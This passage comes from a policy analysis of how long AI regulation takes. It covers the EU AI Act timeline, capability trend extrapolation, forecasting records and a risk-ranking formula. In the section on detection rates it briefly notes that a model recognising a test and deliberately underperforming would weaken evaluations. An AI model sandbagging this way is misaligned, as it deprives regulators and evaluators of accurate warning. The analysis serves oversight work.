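The regulator's 30 months might divide like this.

| Part | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Staff study the scenario and estimate its likelihood and severity | 5 |
| Decision | Ministers choose a measure | 2 |
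| Drafting | Lawyers write the rule and consult clinics and developers | 5 |
| Adoption | Parliament debates and passes it | 8 |
| Standards and staffing | Engineers write the tests, and the regulator hires inspectors | 7 |
| Entry into force | Clinics get notice before the duties bind them | 3 |

Some steps can overlap. If the engineers wrote the tests while parliament debated the bill, the seven months of standards work would fit inside the eight months of adoption, and the action time would fall to 23 months, one month less than the lead time. But the engineers would be writing tests for a text that parliament could still change.

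In the European Union, a law's "entry into force" often only starts a transition period, and its duties bind companies from a later "application" date, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The lead-time condition therefore depends on the application date.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI systems whose use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The dates below come from the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

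| Date | Step | Whole months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 31 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | 37 |
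| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models apply | 51 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 87 |

For the listed uses, 40 of the 79 months come after the act entered into force, so negotiation accounts for less than half of the total. The 79 months also leave out the work before the proposal. EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, and counting from that request gives 86 months.

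The duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date by 16 months. The legislators' stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

A standard turns a legal duty into something an engineer can check. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they comply with the duties it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023, seven months before Council and Parliament agreed on the AI Act. According to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August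 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure to save time, they would skip the formal vote on drafts that passed public consultation, publish them, and address any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS (2025) reported that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members of the technical committee feared the changes could undermine consensus.

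One of the main standards, on how a company manages the quality of its AI systems, followed in July 2026. The Commission has to check each standard before it gains legal effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This one applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That is about 41 months after the request and ten weeks after companies would have needed it under the original timetable. The EU missed that date even though it had overlapped standards work with adoption, as the health regulator might.

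Legislators have now set fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. This gives companies certainty, but if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will apply before there is an agreed way to test compliance.

Staffing took time too. The first bans have applied since February 2025, but national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 18 months later. The Commission likewise could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties began. In the omnibus, legislators urge the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff, but only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty.

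The effects of a late rule can also outlast the delay. Under the act, a high-risk system already lawfully on sale when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can go on selling the same type. Systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule. If the dosing rule had a similar clause, the services that opened in January 2029 would escape the July 2029 rule until their developers made a significant change, so a six-month delay could leave them unregulated for years. Lawyers might also argue over whether a faulty update counted as a significant change.

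### Laws that moved faster

The omnibus took much less time. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025, and the law entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied six days later. Postponing a duty also requires no new standards or inspectors.

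The same law will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Council and Parliament added this ban during their negotiations. It takes effect in December 2026, about seven months after they agreed on it, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*.

Seven months is quick, but the ban came after the harm. Legislators justified it by citing the widespread use of such systems since they adopted the original act. If they had chosen this scenario while negotiating that act, the ban could have started with the others in February 2025, 22 months earlier. They might not have agreed on it then, though, because a ban is easier to pass once victims have come forward.

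American federal laws show a similar spread. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI dating from January 2020 to January 2026. They give three examples of the time between proposal and enactment:

- 664 days for a section on a hydrology fellowship, which names AI as a possible research topic
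- 445 days for a programme that trains government purchasing staff in AI
- 435 days for a section on systems and processes in a law against human trafficking

The three laws took about 22, 15 and 14 months to adopt. The researchers picked them as examples of laws that took more than a year, so the figures are not an average. The sample includes only bills that passed. None of the laws imposes a contested duty on AI developers, and it's hard to say whether one that did would take more or less time. Opponents can slow a contested bill, but a minor one can wait a long time because nobody is in a hurry. The figures also cover only adoption, one of the six parts of action time.

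Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the gap of under 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 models. At that pace, a developer would release six more versions while the 664-day bill was pending. Version numbers are a poor measure of danger, but a bill written around one model's test results could be out of date before it passed.

### Tools that need no new law

A regulator that cannot finish a law in time may still have quicker tools. Under the omnibus, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, with some exceptions where a specialist regulator is in charge. If national authorities ask the Office to act on such a system, it has four months to tell them whether it will.

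Information requests mainly shorten the assessment. If the health regulator had a similar power and used it to get a developer's test results, cutting the assessment from five months to two, the action time would fall to 27 months, still three months longer than the lead time. A power to stop sales would help more, but the regulator could use it only if parliament had already granted it.

Voluntary agreements can be made without parliament. A developer can let a government institute test a model as soon as the two sides agree on terms, but it can also refuse. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, pointed out that American and British safety institutes depended on developers' goodwill and might never see the most capable models that companies used internally. They proposed that an agency regularly interview staff at the three to five leading developers, perhaps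 every month, so that officials heard of new abilities before they became urgent. This could give regulators more lead time.

Emergency procedures are faster still, but they don't always cover AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added emergency procedures for checking and supervising products to six laws, including those on machinery and general product safety, but not to the AI Act. The procedures also concern emergencies in the EU's internal market, so they may be of little use against a dangerous AI system that doesn't disrupt the supply of goods.

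If AI systems began to speed up AI research dangerously, Wasil and colleagues would want the American government, within 48 hours, to halt work on the system, secure its weights (the trained values that make up a model) and convene experts. An agency could do this only if it had already planned for that scenario, decided what would trigger a response, trained the staff who take the calls and held drills, so much of the work would have to be done months or years before. For a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights, they put most of the effort into prevention, because nobody can take the weights back.

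### The horizon an assessor needs

Assessors look for new scenarios in periodic reviews and publish a list after each one, so a scenario that just misses one review has to wait for the next.

Suppose the health regulator reviews its list in January 2027 and January 2029, and looks 30 months ahead because its action time is 30 months. The first review covers scenarios that arrive by July 2029, so it misses one that arrives in August 2029. When the regulator starts work on that scenario in January 2029, it has seven months for a 30-month job and will finish 23 months late.

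To avoid this, the horizon has to cover the wait as well:

horizon ≥ time between reviews + action time

With reviews every 24 months and an action time of 30 months, the horizon must be 24 + 30 = 54 months. The January 2027 review would cover scenarios arriving by July 2031. If a scenario were due in August 2031, the regulator would choose it at the January 2029 review, leaving 31 months for 30 months of work. The formula assumes that the predicted arrival date is correct.

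The table applies it to the measures above. The real action times are too short because they start at the Commission's proposal, which leaves out assessment and drafting.

| Measure | Action time in months | Horizon with reviews every 24 months | Horizon with reviews every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The omnibus, from proposal to the new ban | About 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Dosing rule | 30 | 54 | 36 |
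| AI Act duties for listed uses | 79 | 103 | 85 |
| AI Act duties for regulated products | 87 | 111 | 93 |

Few published assessments look as far ahead as the lower rows require. The British register uses five years for accidents, which is enough for the dosing rule with six months left over. Its two-year period for malicious acts would leave no time for action if reviews were two years apart. The Government Office for Science's five worlds describe 2030, which was about 42 to 54 months away when they were published. The experts in the Delphi study estimated harms up to September 2030, 60 months after they began. A regulator with a 30-month action time could rely on those estimates only until about March 2028. After that, it would need a new survey to cover scenarios that arrive just after September 2030.

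The British register serves emergency planners, who build stockpiles and train response teams. That work usually takes less time than passing a law, so a shorter horizon may suit them. But the register is a poor guide for a department deciding which dangers to regulate, because an assessment made for measures that take a year covers too short a period for measures that take five.

A longer horizon lets in more scenarios and makes their arrival dates and likelihoods harder to estimate. More frequent reviews would reduce the need for one. In the table, moving from two-year to six-month reviews shortens the required horizon by 18 months without requiring parliament to work any faster. The interim reviews could be brief. Staff would check whether any arrival date had moved or any new scenario had appeared, and leave the full ranking for the main review.

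### Whether a general law can come first

One objection is that the regulator need not choose a scenario before starting on a law. A legislature can pass a general law, such as one requiring every AI system used in health care to be safe, and the regulator can apply it to cases as they arise. The European Commission proposed a technology-neutral definition of AI in 2021 so that the AI Act would not depend on one kind of software. The Council narrowed the definition before agreeing its position.

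The dosing scenario supports this objection. If an EU regulator classed the service as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the act's high-risk duties would apply to it from 2 August 2028, five months before the first service opens. They would apply even if nobody drafting the act had thought of automatic dosing at home.

But a general duty does not specify what an inspector should check. The inspector has to know that patients with weak kidneys are most likely to be harmed, how large an error is acceptable, and whether the developer must repeat the test after each update. Somebody has to work this out from a scenario, then write the test and train people to run it. The new quality management standard would not settle these points, since it deals with how a company organises its checks.

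The ban on sexual images shows a case where general wording was not enough. The original act already banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but legislators decided in 2026 that they needed an explicit prohibition. The new ban describes the images precisely but leaves the safeguards flexible, asking developers for "reasonable and adequate" measures that match the current state of the art. This seems sensible, because safeguards will probably change faster than the harm does.

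Hung and colleagues describe the same balance. Rules that are too specific may lock in the wrong safeguard, while rules that are too loose leave loopholes. Their count suggests that American federal documents often stay general. Of 332 documents that mention attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in their security, 73 set out clear measures. Of the nine that mention risks from several AI agents interacting, one does. An AI model sorted the documents after a trial on only six of them, so the exact numbers may be off. The study also left out most general laws that affect AI without naming it, and those may fill some of the gaps.

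There is a case against early legislation of any kind. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the AI Act may be premature, could tie institutions to rules that do not fit how AI develops, and will be hard to amend. Legislators had to revise parts of it before they applied, including the definition of a safety component. But they amended it in about eight months, and they postponed the high-risk duties because standards and authorities were late, not because the Act had aimed at the wrong kind of AI. The experience so far supports passing the general law early and starting the slow technical work as soon as somebody can describe what to test.

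A general law saves the most time in the drafting and adoption stages. If the health regulator already had the legal power it needed, it could skip those stages, which take 13 months, and its action time would fall from 30 months to 17. It would then be ready for a scenario chosen in January 2027 by June 2028, seven months before the services open. With reviews every two years, the regulator would still need a horizon of 41 months to have the kidney test written and the inspectors trained in time.

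## How early a dangerous capability can be foreseen

The lead-time condition and the horizon formula both treat the arrival date as known. The dosing example assumes January 2029, but real assessors have to estimate the date from earlier signs, such as trends in test results, expert forecasts, and lesser abilities that tend to appear before a dangerous one.

### Tests, spread and harm

A new AI capability has three dates that are easy to confuse. They are, in order, when somebody shows in a test that a model has the capability, when many people can use it, and when somebody is harmed.

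Suppose a developer's model first passes a demanding dosing examination in March 2028, the home services open in January 2029, and the first mass overdose happens in 2031. If the health regulator waits for the examination result, it has ten months to act before patients are exposed. It would need 17 months, even with the legal powers already in place. It would have plenty of time before the overdose itself, but nobody can know in advance the date of an event that has a 4% chance of happening each year.

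The arrival date of a scenario depends on who needs the capability. If one government could do the damage with a model it has trained or stolen, the harm could begin about when the capability first appears in tests. If the scenario needs thousands of criminals, it cannot begin until the capability has spread. Two scenarios that rely on the same hacking ability can therefore arrive a year apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND. They attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to people answering about different stages.

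In biology, several steps can separate a test result from harm. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. Someone who wants to start an epidemic still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the virus. Each step takes time and may fail, but a regulator cannot tell from the protocol study how long the steps would take.

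Harm can also come before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents. An ability can spread before anyone has measured it if users discover something the developer's testers missed.

Developers can withdraw a closed model because it stays on their own servers, but they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore roughly measures how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. AISI estimated this lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that still held, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in January 2027 would be available for download between July and November.

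Security officials could use those months to repair the weaknesses that the closed model had exposed, but most of the laws described so far would need more time. The lag is only a pattern in past releases, and a single company could end it at once by publishing its best model.

The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, includes a similar idea. Signatories must protect their models against theft, but the duty lapses for any model less capable than one that people can already download, since guarding the weaker model would achieve little. The release of a strong open-weight model can therefore lift the required safeguards from several closed models on the same day.

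### Extending the trend in cyber capability

Cyber capability is one of the best cases for extrapolation because testers can measure it in a consistent unit, the time a human expert would need to complete a task. They give AI models hacking tasks of different lengths and record the longest that the models can complete alone.

A regulator can set a capability threshold in the same units. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a research organisation that measures AI abilities, places one at tasks that take a median human expert eight hours, which the model must solve half the time. If today's best model manages one-hour tasks, its task length has to grow eightfold, or double three times. The general rule is

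months to reach the threshold = doubling time × log₂(growth needed)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Growth needed | Months at an 8-month doubling time | Months at a 4.7-month doubling time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
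| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 times | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| 64 times | 48 | 28 | 20 |

A regulator that started work in November 2025 on a measure with an action time of 18 months would finish in May 2027. At the slower rate, eightfold growth would arrive in November 2027, so the measure would be six months early. At the faster rate, estimated after three more months of data, it would arrive in January 2027, and the measure would be four months late.

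The error in trend extrapolation grows with the distance to the threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Extrapolation is therefore most reliable for thresholds that models have nearly reached, where it gives the least warning.

Uncertainty about how capable a model must be to be dangerous adds to the error. If some experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can do eight-hour tasks and others think 32-hour tasks, their thresholds are two doublings apart. Even if they all accept the same trend, their forecast dates will differ by 16 months at the slower rate and about nine months at the faster one.

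After February, two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Suppose a threshold is 64 times the task length that the 4.7-month trend predicted for a new model, and the model reaches four times the predicted length. The remaining sixteenfold growth takes four doublings, which is about 19 months if the old rate resumes but 12 months if task length now doubles every three months. A single model above the trend is consistent with either rate, so an assessor would need several more models to tell them apart, and months would pass before those arrived.

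AISI also tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from an initial foothold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. AISI noted that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks (quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

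Testers who count only complete successes get little warning of long attacks of this kind. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that gets each step right 87% of the time completes the whole attack about 1% of the time, so ten attempts will probably all fail. At 93% it completes the attack about 10% of the time, and at 98.4% about 60%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in complete successes, and testers would foresee the capability earlier if they recorded how many steps each model completed.

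A regulator can conclude from the six-in-ten success rate that lack of skill has become a much smaller obstacle to carrying out an attack. The rate does not measure success against real companies, because the model starts inside the network and the tests take place in a controlled environment.

OpenAI's designations show how little time can separate two capability thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and designated its first Critical model in September. A regulator that had started a 17-month task at the first designation would still have had ten months left at the second.

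In those seven months, task length would have grown about 1.8 times at the slower AISI rate and 2.8 times at the faster one. The two thresholds may have been quite close together in ability, or progress may have been faster than the trend, as it was for the two models in AISI's tests. A company may also designate a model High as a precaution, well before the model reaches the threshold, in which case the dates would reflect the company's caution more than the model's ability.

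Cyber capabilities could also grow faster than past trends suggest, because AI is starting to do part of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that this could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner while human institutions keep working at their usual speed. For example, a threshold might be three doublings away, which would normally take 14 months. If AI doubled the pace of progress after six months, the remaining eight months of work would take four, and capabilities would reach the threshold after ten months.

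Chan and colleagues caution that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real research teams could limit the effect. Much of the existing evidence comes from software tests that leave out other research work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. A jump in these figures could appear before the resulting models are built, and so give an earlier warning than any test score. But the companies hold the data and may be reluctant to share it, because competitors would want it too.

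### What forecasters' records show

Where nobody has a measured trend, assessors ask people. A forecaster's record is easy to describe in principle. If somebody gives 20% to each of 100 events, about 20 of them should happen. Sarma and colleagues find that the forecasting of advanced AI lacks the resolved forecasts needed for such a check. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, by its own account, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

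Expert forecasts of AI capabilities have changed substantially within a year. Two large surveys of AI researchers, a year apart, asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer moved from 2060 to 2047. For the full automation of human labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

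An estimate that moves 13 years in a single year was probably not well founded. Forecasters who use their evidence well should expect their earlier and later revisions to roughly balance, because their forecasts should already include any news they can predict. Repeated moves in the same direction suggest that forecasters are reacting late to the evidence. The review reports that forecasts from surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, the expected arrival of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five.

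Metaculus dates have also moved later at times, which does not necessarily mean the earlier forecast was too early, though people tend to read it that way. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 20% chance of arriving in each year, which puts the median arrival about three years away. If a year passes and the capability has not arrived, the median is still about three years away, so the forecast date has moved a year later although the forecaster's view has not changed. To show that the first forecast was wrong, someone would have to compare many such dates with what happened.

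In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked biology and security experts and general forecasters with proven records about AI-enabled biological risk. Most expected that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Further testing then suggested that a model already had. The institute has since said that, judging by recent test results, the experts on its wider AI panel also appear to be substantially underestimating progress.

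The biology forecast missed the date of a test result by at least five years, in a field the experts knew well. That single error doesn't show that their estimates of deaths were equally wrong, because those estimates depend on the steps after the test, where biologists and security officials have experience and AI researchers mostly don't. A regulator might reasonably distrust an expert panel's forecast of when a model will pass a test and still listen to the panel's judgment of what a criminal could do with the model.

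How often capabilities are assessed matters as much as how accurately. Sarma and colleagues write that yearly assessments will be too slow if the most disruptive capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The doubling time for cyber tasks supports this view. At 4.7 months, about two and a half doublings would occur between yearly surveys.

### Watching for precursor abilities

A precursor is a lesser ability that a model is expected to acquire before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use precursors. They list ways a future model could cause harm, work out which abilities would have to come first, and write tests for those abilities. If a model shows these abilities, the developer stops work on it or withholds its release until stronger precautions are in place.

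Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses tests of general abilities as an early sign of high-risk abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards, and sets out protocols for detecting when a model reaches them at any stage of its life cycle.

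Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that models probably gain some abilities in a certain order. A model will likely learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can prove such an order in general, because researchers don't understand well how abilities arise in training. A model might find a way to do harm without the expected precursor ability. The precursor and the dangerous ability might also appear together because both result from some third improvement. In either case, the precursor would give regulators no time to act.

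Even when a precursor appears before the danger, the size of the gap between them matters. If the gap is one doubling, and capability doubles every 4.7 months, a company that tests every six months could find both in the same round of tests. Developers therefore have to test more often as progress speeds up. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that there may be too few model generations before the dangerous one to build a record of successful predictions.

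Barnett and Thiergart's objection is much stronger against developers who use precursors to claim safety than against regulators who use them as a warning. A developer who argues that its next model will be safe because the current one lacks the precursors is relying entirely on the precursors appearing first, which nobody has established. A regulator that starts preparing when it sees a precursor wastes some work if that order is wrong. Barnett and Thiergart still think developers should run the tests, but they object to treating a clean result as proof of safety. They want companies to publish and defend the assumptions behind such claims, with outside experts as judges.

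### How far past a threshold a model gets before tests find it

Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability that an AI system has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late such abilities are discovered.

In one theoretical account of testing, danger lies on a single scale and evaluators have tests spread along it. A test aimed above the model's true level reveals nothing. A test at or below that level may or may not reveal the ability. The evaluators report the highest level that any test has revealed, which is a lower bound on how dangerous the model is.

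The quality of the tests is a number, r, for the rate at which they detect ability per unit of the scale. Suppose r is 0.5 and the model is one unit past the threshold. Cut that unit into ten slices. Tests in each slice have a 5% chance of revealing the ability, so the chance that every slice misses is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With ever thinner slices, that figure approaches e^(−0.5), or 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of detection. In general, if r stays constant,

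chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−r × distance past the threshold)

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of detection if r = 0.5 | Chance of detection if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 22% | 63% |
| 1 unit | 39% | 86% |
| 2 units | 63% | 98% |
| 4.6 units | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With r = 0.5, the chance that the tests have raised the alarm reaches 50% only when the model is about 1.4 units past the threshold. If one unit is one doubling of task length and the threshold is eight hours, the model could by then do tasks of about 21 hours. Going from eight hours to 21 would take 11 months at AISI's slower rate and six and a half months at the faster one.

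Better tests also detect the crossing sooner on average. In the paper's illustration, the threshold is 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and danger rises by one unit per period. When the tests detect the crossing, they do so about 1.5 periods late if r = 0.5 and 0.5 periods late if r = 2. The weaker tests (r = 0.5) miss it entirely in just under 10% of cases.

That figure depends on evaluators sustaining their effort beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues also tried a version in which the money or ideas run out one unit past the threshold, and r falls to 0.1 after that. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to about 40%. If the threshold is in the thinly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%, even for the set that started stronger. A company could therefore have an excellent record on today's models and almost no way to notice the next kind of danger.

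If evaluators put all their tests beyond the threshold, they would not see a model approaching it, and the first result could come as a shock. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the best models' current level and tests for more severe abilities. They also say that evaluators who start late need to spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

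A regulator that wants time to act can set its alarm below the capability level it considers dangerous. Suppose it needs 17 months, which is 3.6 doublings at the faster rate, and wants a 90% chance that tests will have detected the alarm level before those months begin. With r = 2, detection takes another 1.2 doublings, so the alarm has to be set about 4.8 doublings below the dangerous level. If eight-hour tasks are dangerous, that means tasks of roughly 18 minutes. With poorer tests (r = 0.5), the alarm would have to be set at tasks of less than two minutes, where it would be nearly meaningless.

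These percentages don't describe a real set of tests, because Bova and colleagues chose the values for illustration. They write that their assumptions are "unlikely to hold in practise". Dangers may not all fit on one scale, since an AI model can be good at hacking and bad at deception. Real tests also produce false alarms, which their mathematics leaves out. Bova and colleagues could not work out the value of r from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

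The assumption that r is constant is probably the most optimistic. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would lower r just where danger is greatest. Commercial pressure can have the same effect, because rivals' release dates leave evaluators less time. Bova and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning, in which a team facing a deadline dismisses an early warning as a false alarm and runs new tests to justify the dismissal. The regulator then gets no warning, even though the original tests worked.

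### The EU duty to forecast the next tier

The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to make their own forecasts. For each large-scale risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of its current models has reached. It then estimates when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

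The company can express its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other developers. After a model goes on sale, the company must make its best efforts to collect information that would improve the estimates. If it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before it proceeds, so a predicted date can trigger work in the present.

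METR's sample framework shows how such an entry might look. It has blanks for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its current tier, and for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR left these empty, so the template shows what a good answer should include but gives no example dates or reasoning.

The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The framework gives the Office the developer's own view of what its unreleased models will soon be able to do, which regulators have mostly lacked. But the estimates cover only the first of the three dates, when the company expects to have a more capable model. The company doesn't have to forecast when a rival will publish a similar model for download, or when criminals will learn to use it.

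Developers and the Commission are still working out how to forecast AI risks. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the signatories' taskforce where participants discussed combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

How a regulator combines developers' forecasts makes a large difference. Suppose three developers each estimate a 50% chance of reaching a tier within 12 months. The average is 50%, but a regulator has to be ready for the first developer to get there. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer reaches the tier is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the companies depend on the same research advances, the probability is between 50% and 87.5%. Relying on the industry average would lead the Office to think it had more time than it does.

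Companies also have reasons to bias their forecasts, since a late date postpones expensive safeguards and an early one can impress investors. The Code calls for each signatory to provide justifications and to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when it sets its safety margin, but it does not expressly require the company to publish a score for its old forecasts. The quality of existing documents gives some cause for doubt. The median company scored 18% on the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and a framework that combined the best practice of every company would have scored only 54%.

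The Office could score the forecasts itself. If 5 to 15 companies fall under the chapter, as its chairs expected, the four listed risks alone would produce between 20 and 60 dated forecasts, with new ones as companies update their frameworks. Some would resolve within a year or two, and the Office could check whether about 80% of the actual dates fell between the 10% and 90% estimates. Many of the forecasts would be right or wrong together because they depend on the same advances, so the Office would learn less from them than from the same number of independent forecasts.

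There has been little time to find out how the duty to forecast works. The Commission has been able to demand information from developers only since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and the duty binds only companies that sign the Code.

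## Ranking risks when the lead time is uncertain

Regulators can rarely predict the month a scenario will arrive, but they still have to decide what their staff should work on this year. Expected harm is a poor guide to that decision, because the scenario with the most expected harm may arrive before any law regulators start work on today could take effect, or so late that the work can wait for years.

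### The gain from starting now

A regulator planning its year needs to know how much more harm it would prevent by starting work on a measure now instead of in a year. Suppose the measure prevents all the harm if it is in force when the scenario arrives, and none if it is late. Then

gain from starting now = likelihood × severity × (chance the measure is ready in time if begun now − chance it is ready in time if begun in a year)

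Take three scenarios that would each do 100 units of harm. The regulator could respond to each with a measure that has an action time of 30 months. The likelihoods cover the next ten years, and any harm occurs on the arrival date.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Arrival, in months from now | Expected harm | Ready if begun now | Ready if begun in a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
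| B | 10% | 24, 36 or 48, equally likely | 10 | 67% | 33% | 3.3 |
| C | 30% | 84 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A measure begun now is ready in month 30, and one begun in a year is ready in month 42. Both are too late for A and in time for C, so waiting a year makes no difference to either. For B, starting now protects people if the scenario arrives in month 36 or 48, while starting in a year protects them only if it arrives in month 48. The gain from starting now is 10% × 100 × 1/3, or 3.3. B therefore comes first, although its expected harm is the lowest of the three.

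The formula amounts to the probability that a scenario arrives between month 30 and month 42. Acting this year instead of delaying makes a difference only in that window, because the regulator would be late for an earlier arrival and in time for a later one either way.

A's zero applies only to the 30-month measure. Suppose the regulator could issue an emergency order in ten months that prevented half the harm. The order would be ready for A if work started now but not if it started in a year, so starting now would gain 20% × 50, or 10, three times the gain from the work on B. The regulator should therefore rank pairs of scenarios and measures. If it ranks scenarios alone, it may drop A when it should be looking for a faster measure.

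C can wait for up to 54 months, and waiting may improve the work. Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to judge its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He thought it plausible that specialist research done too early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. One exception he gave is work with many stages that must be done in order, though he was unsure how many years ahead such work has to begin.

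### How easily the order changes

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the gains.

| Change | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | B |
| B's likelihood is 1%, not 10% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | B |
| B can arrive only in month 24 or 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| C has a 20% chance of arriving in month 36 instead of 84 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | C |
| Every measure takes 11 months | 20 | 0 | 0 | A |
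| Every measure takes 79 months | 0 | 0 | 30 | C |

B stays first even if its likelihood falls to a tenth of the estimate, because the other two gains are zero. But those zeros depend on exact arrival dates, which nobody knows. C overtakes B if the regulator sees more than a one in nine chance that C will arrive between months 30 and 42. C would arrive in that window only if its forecast were wrong by more than three and a half years, but the biosecurity experts' forecast for the virology test was wrong by at least five years.

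The last row uses the time the EU will have taken to apply the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as recruitment. If a measure takes that long, scenario C, which could otherwise wait for years, becomes the one that needs work immediately.

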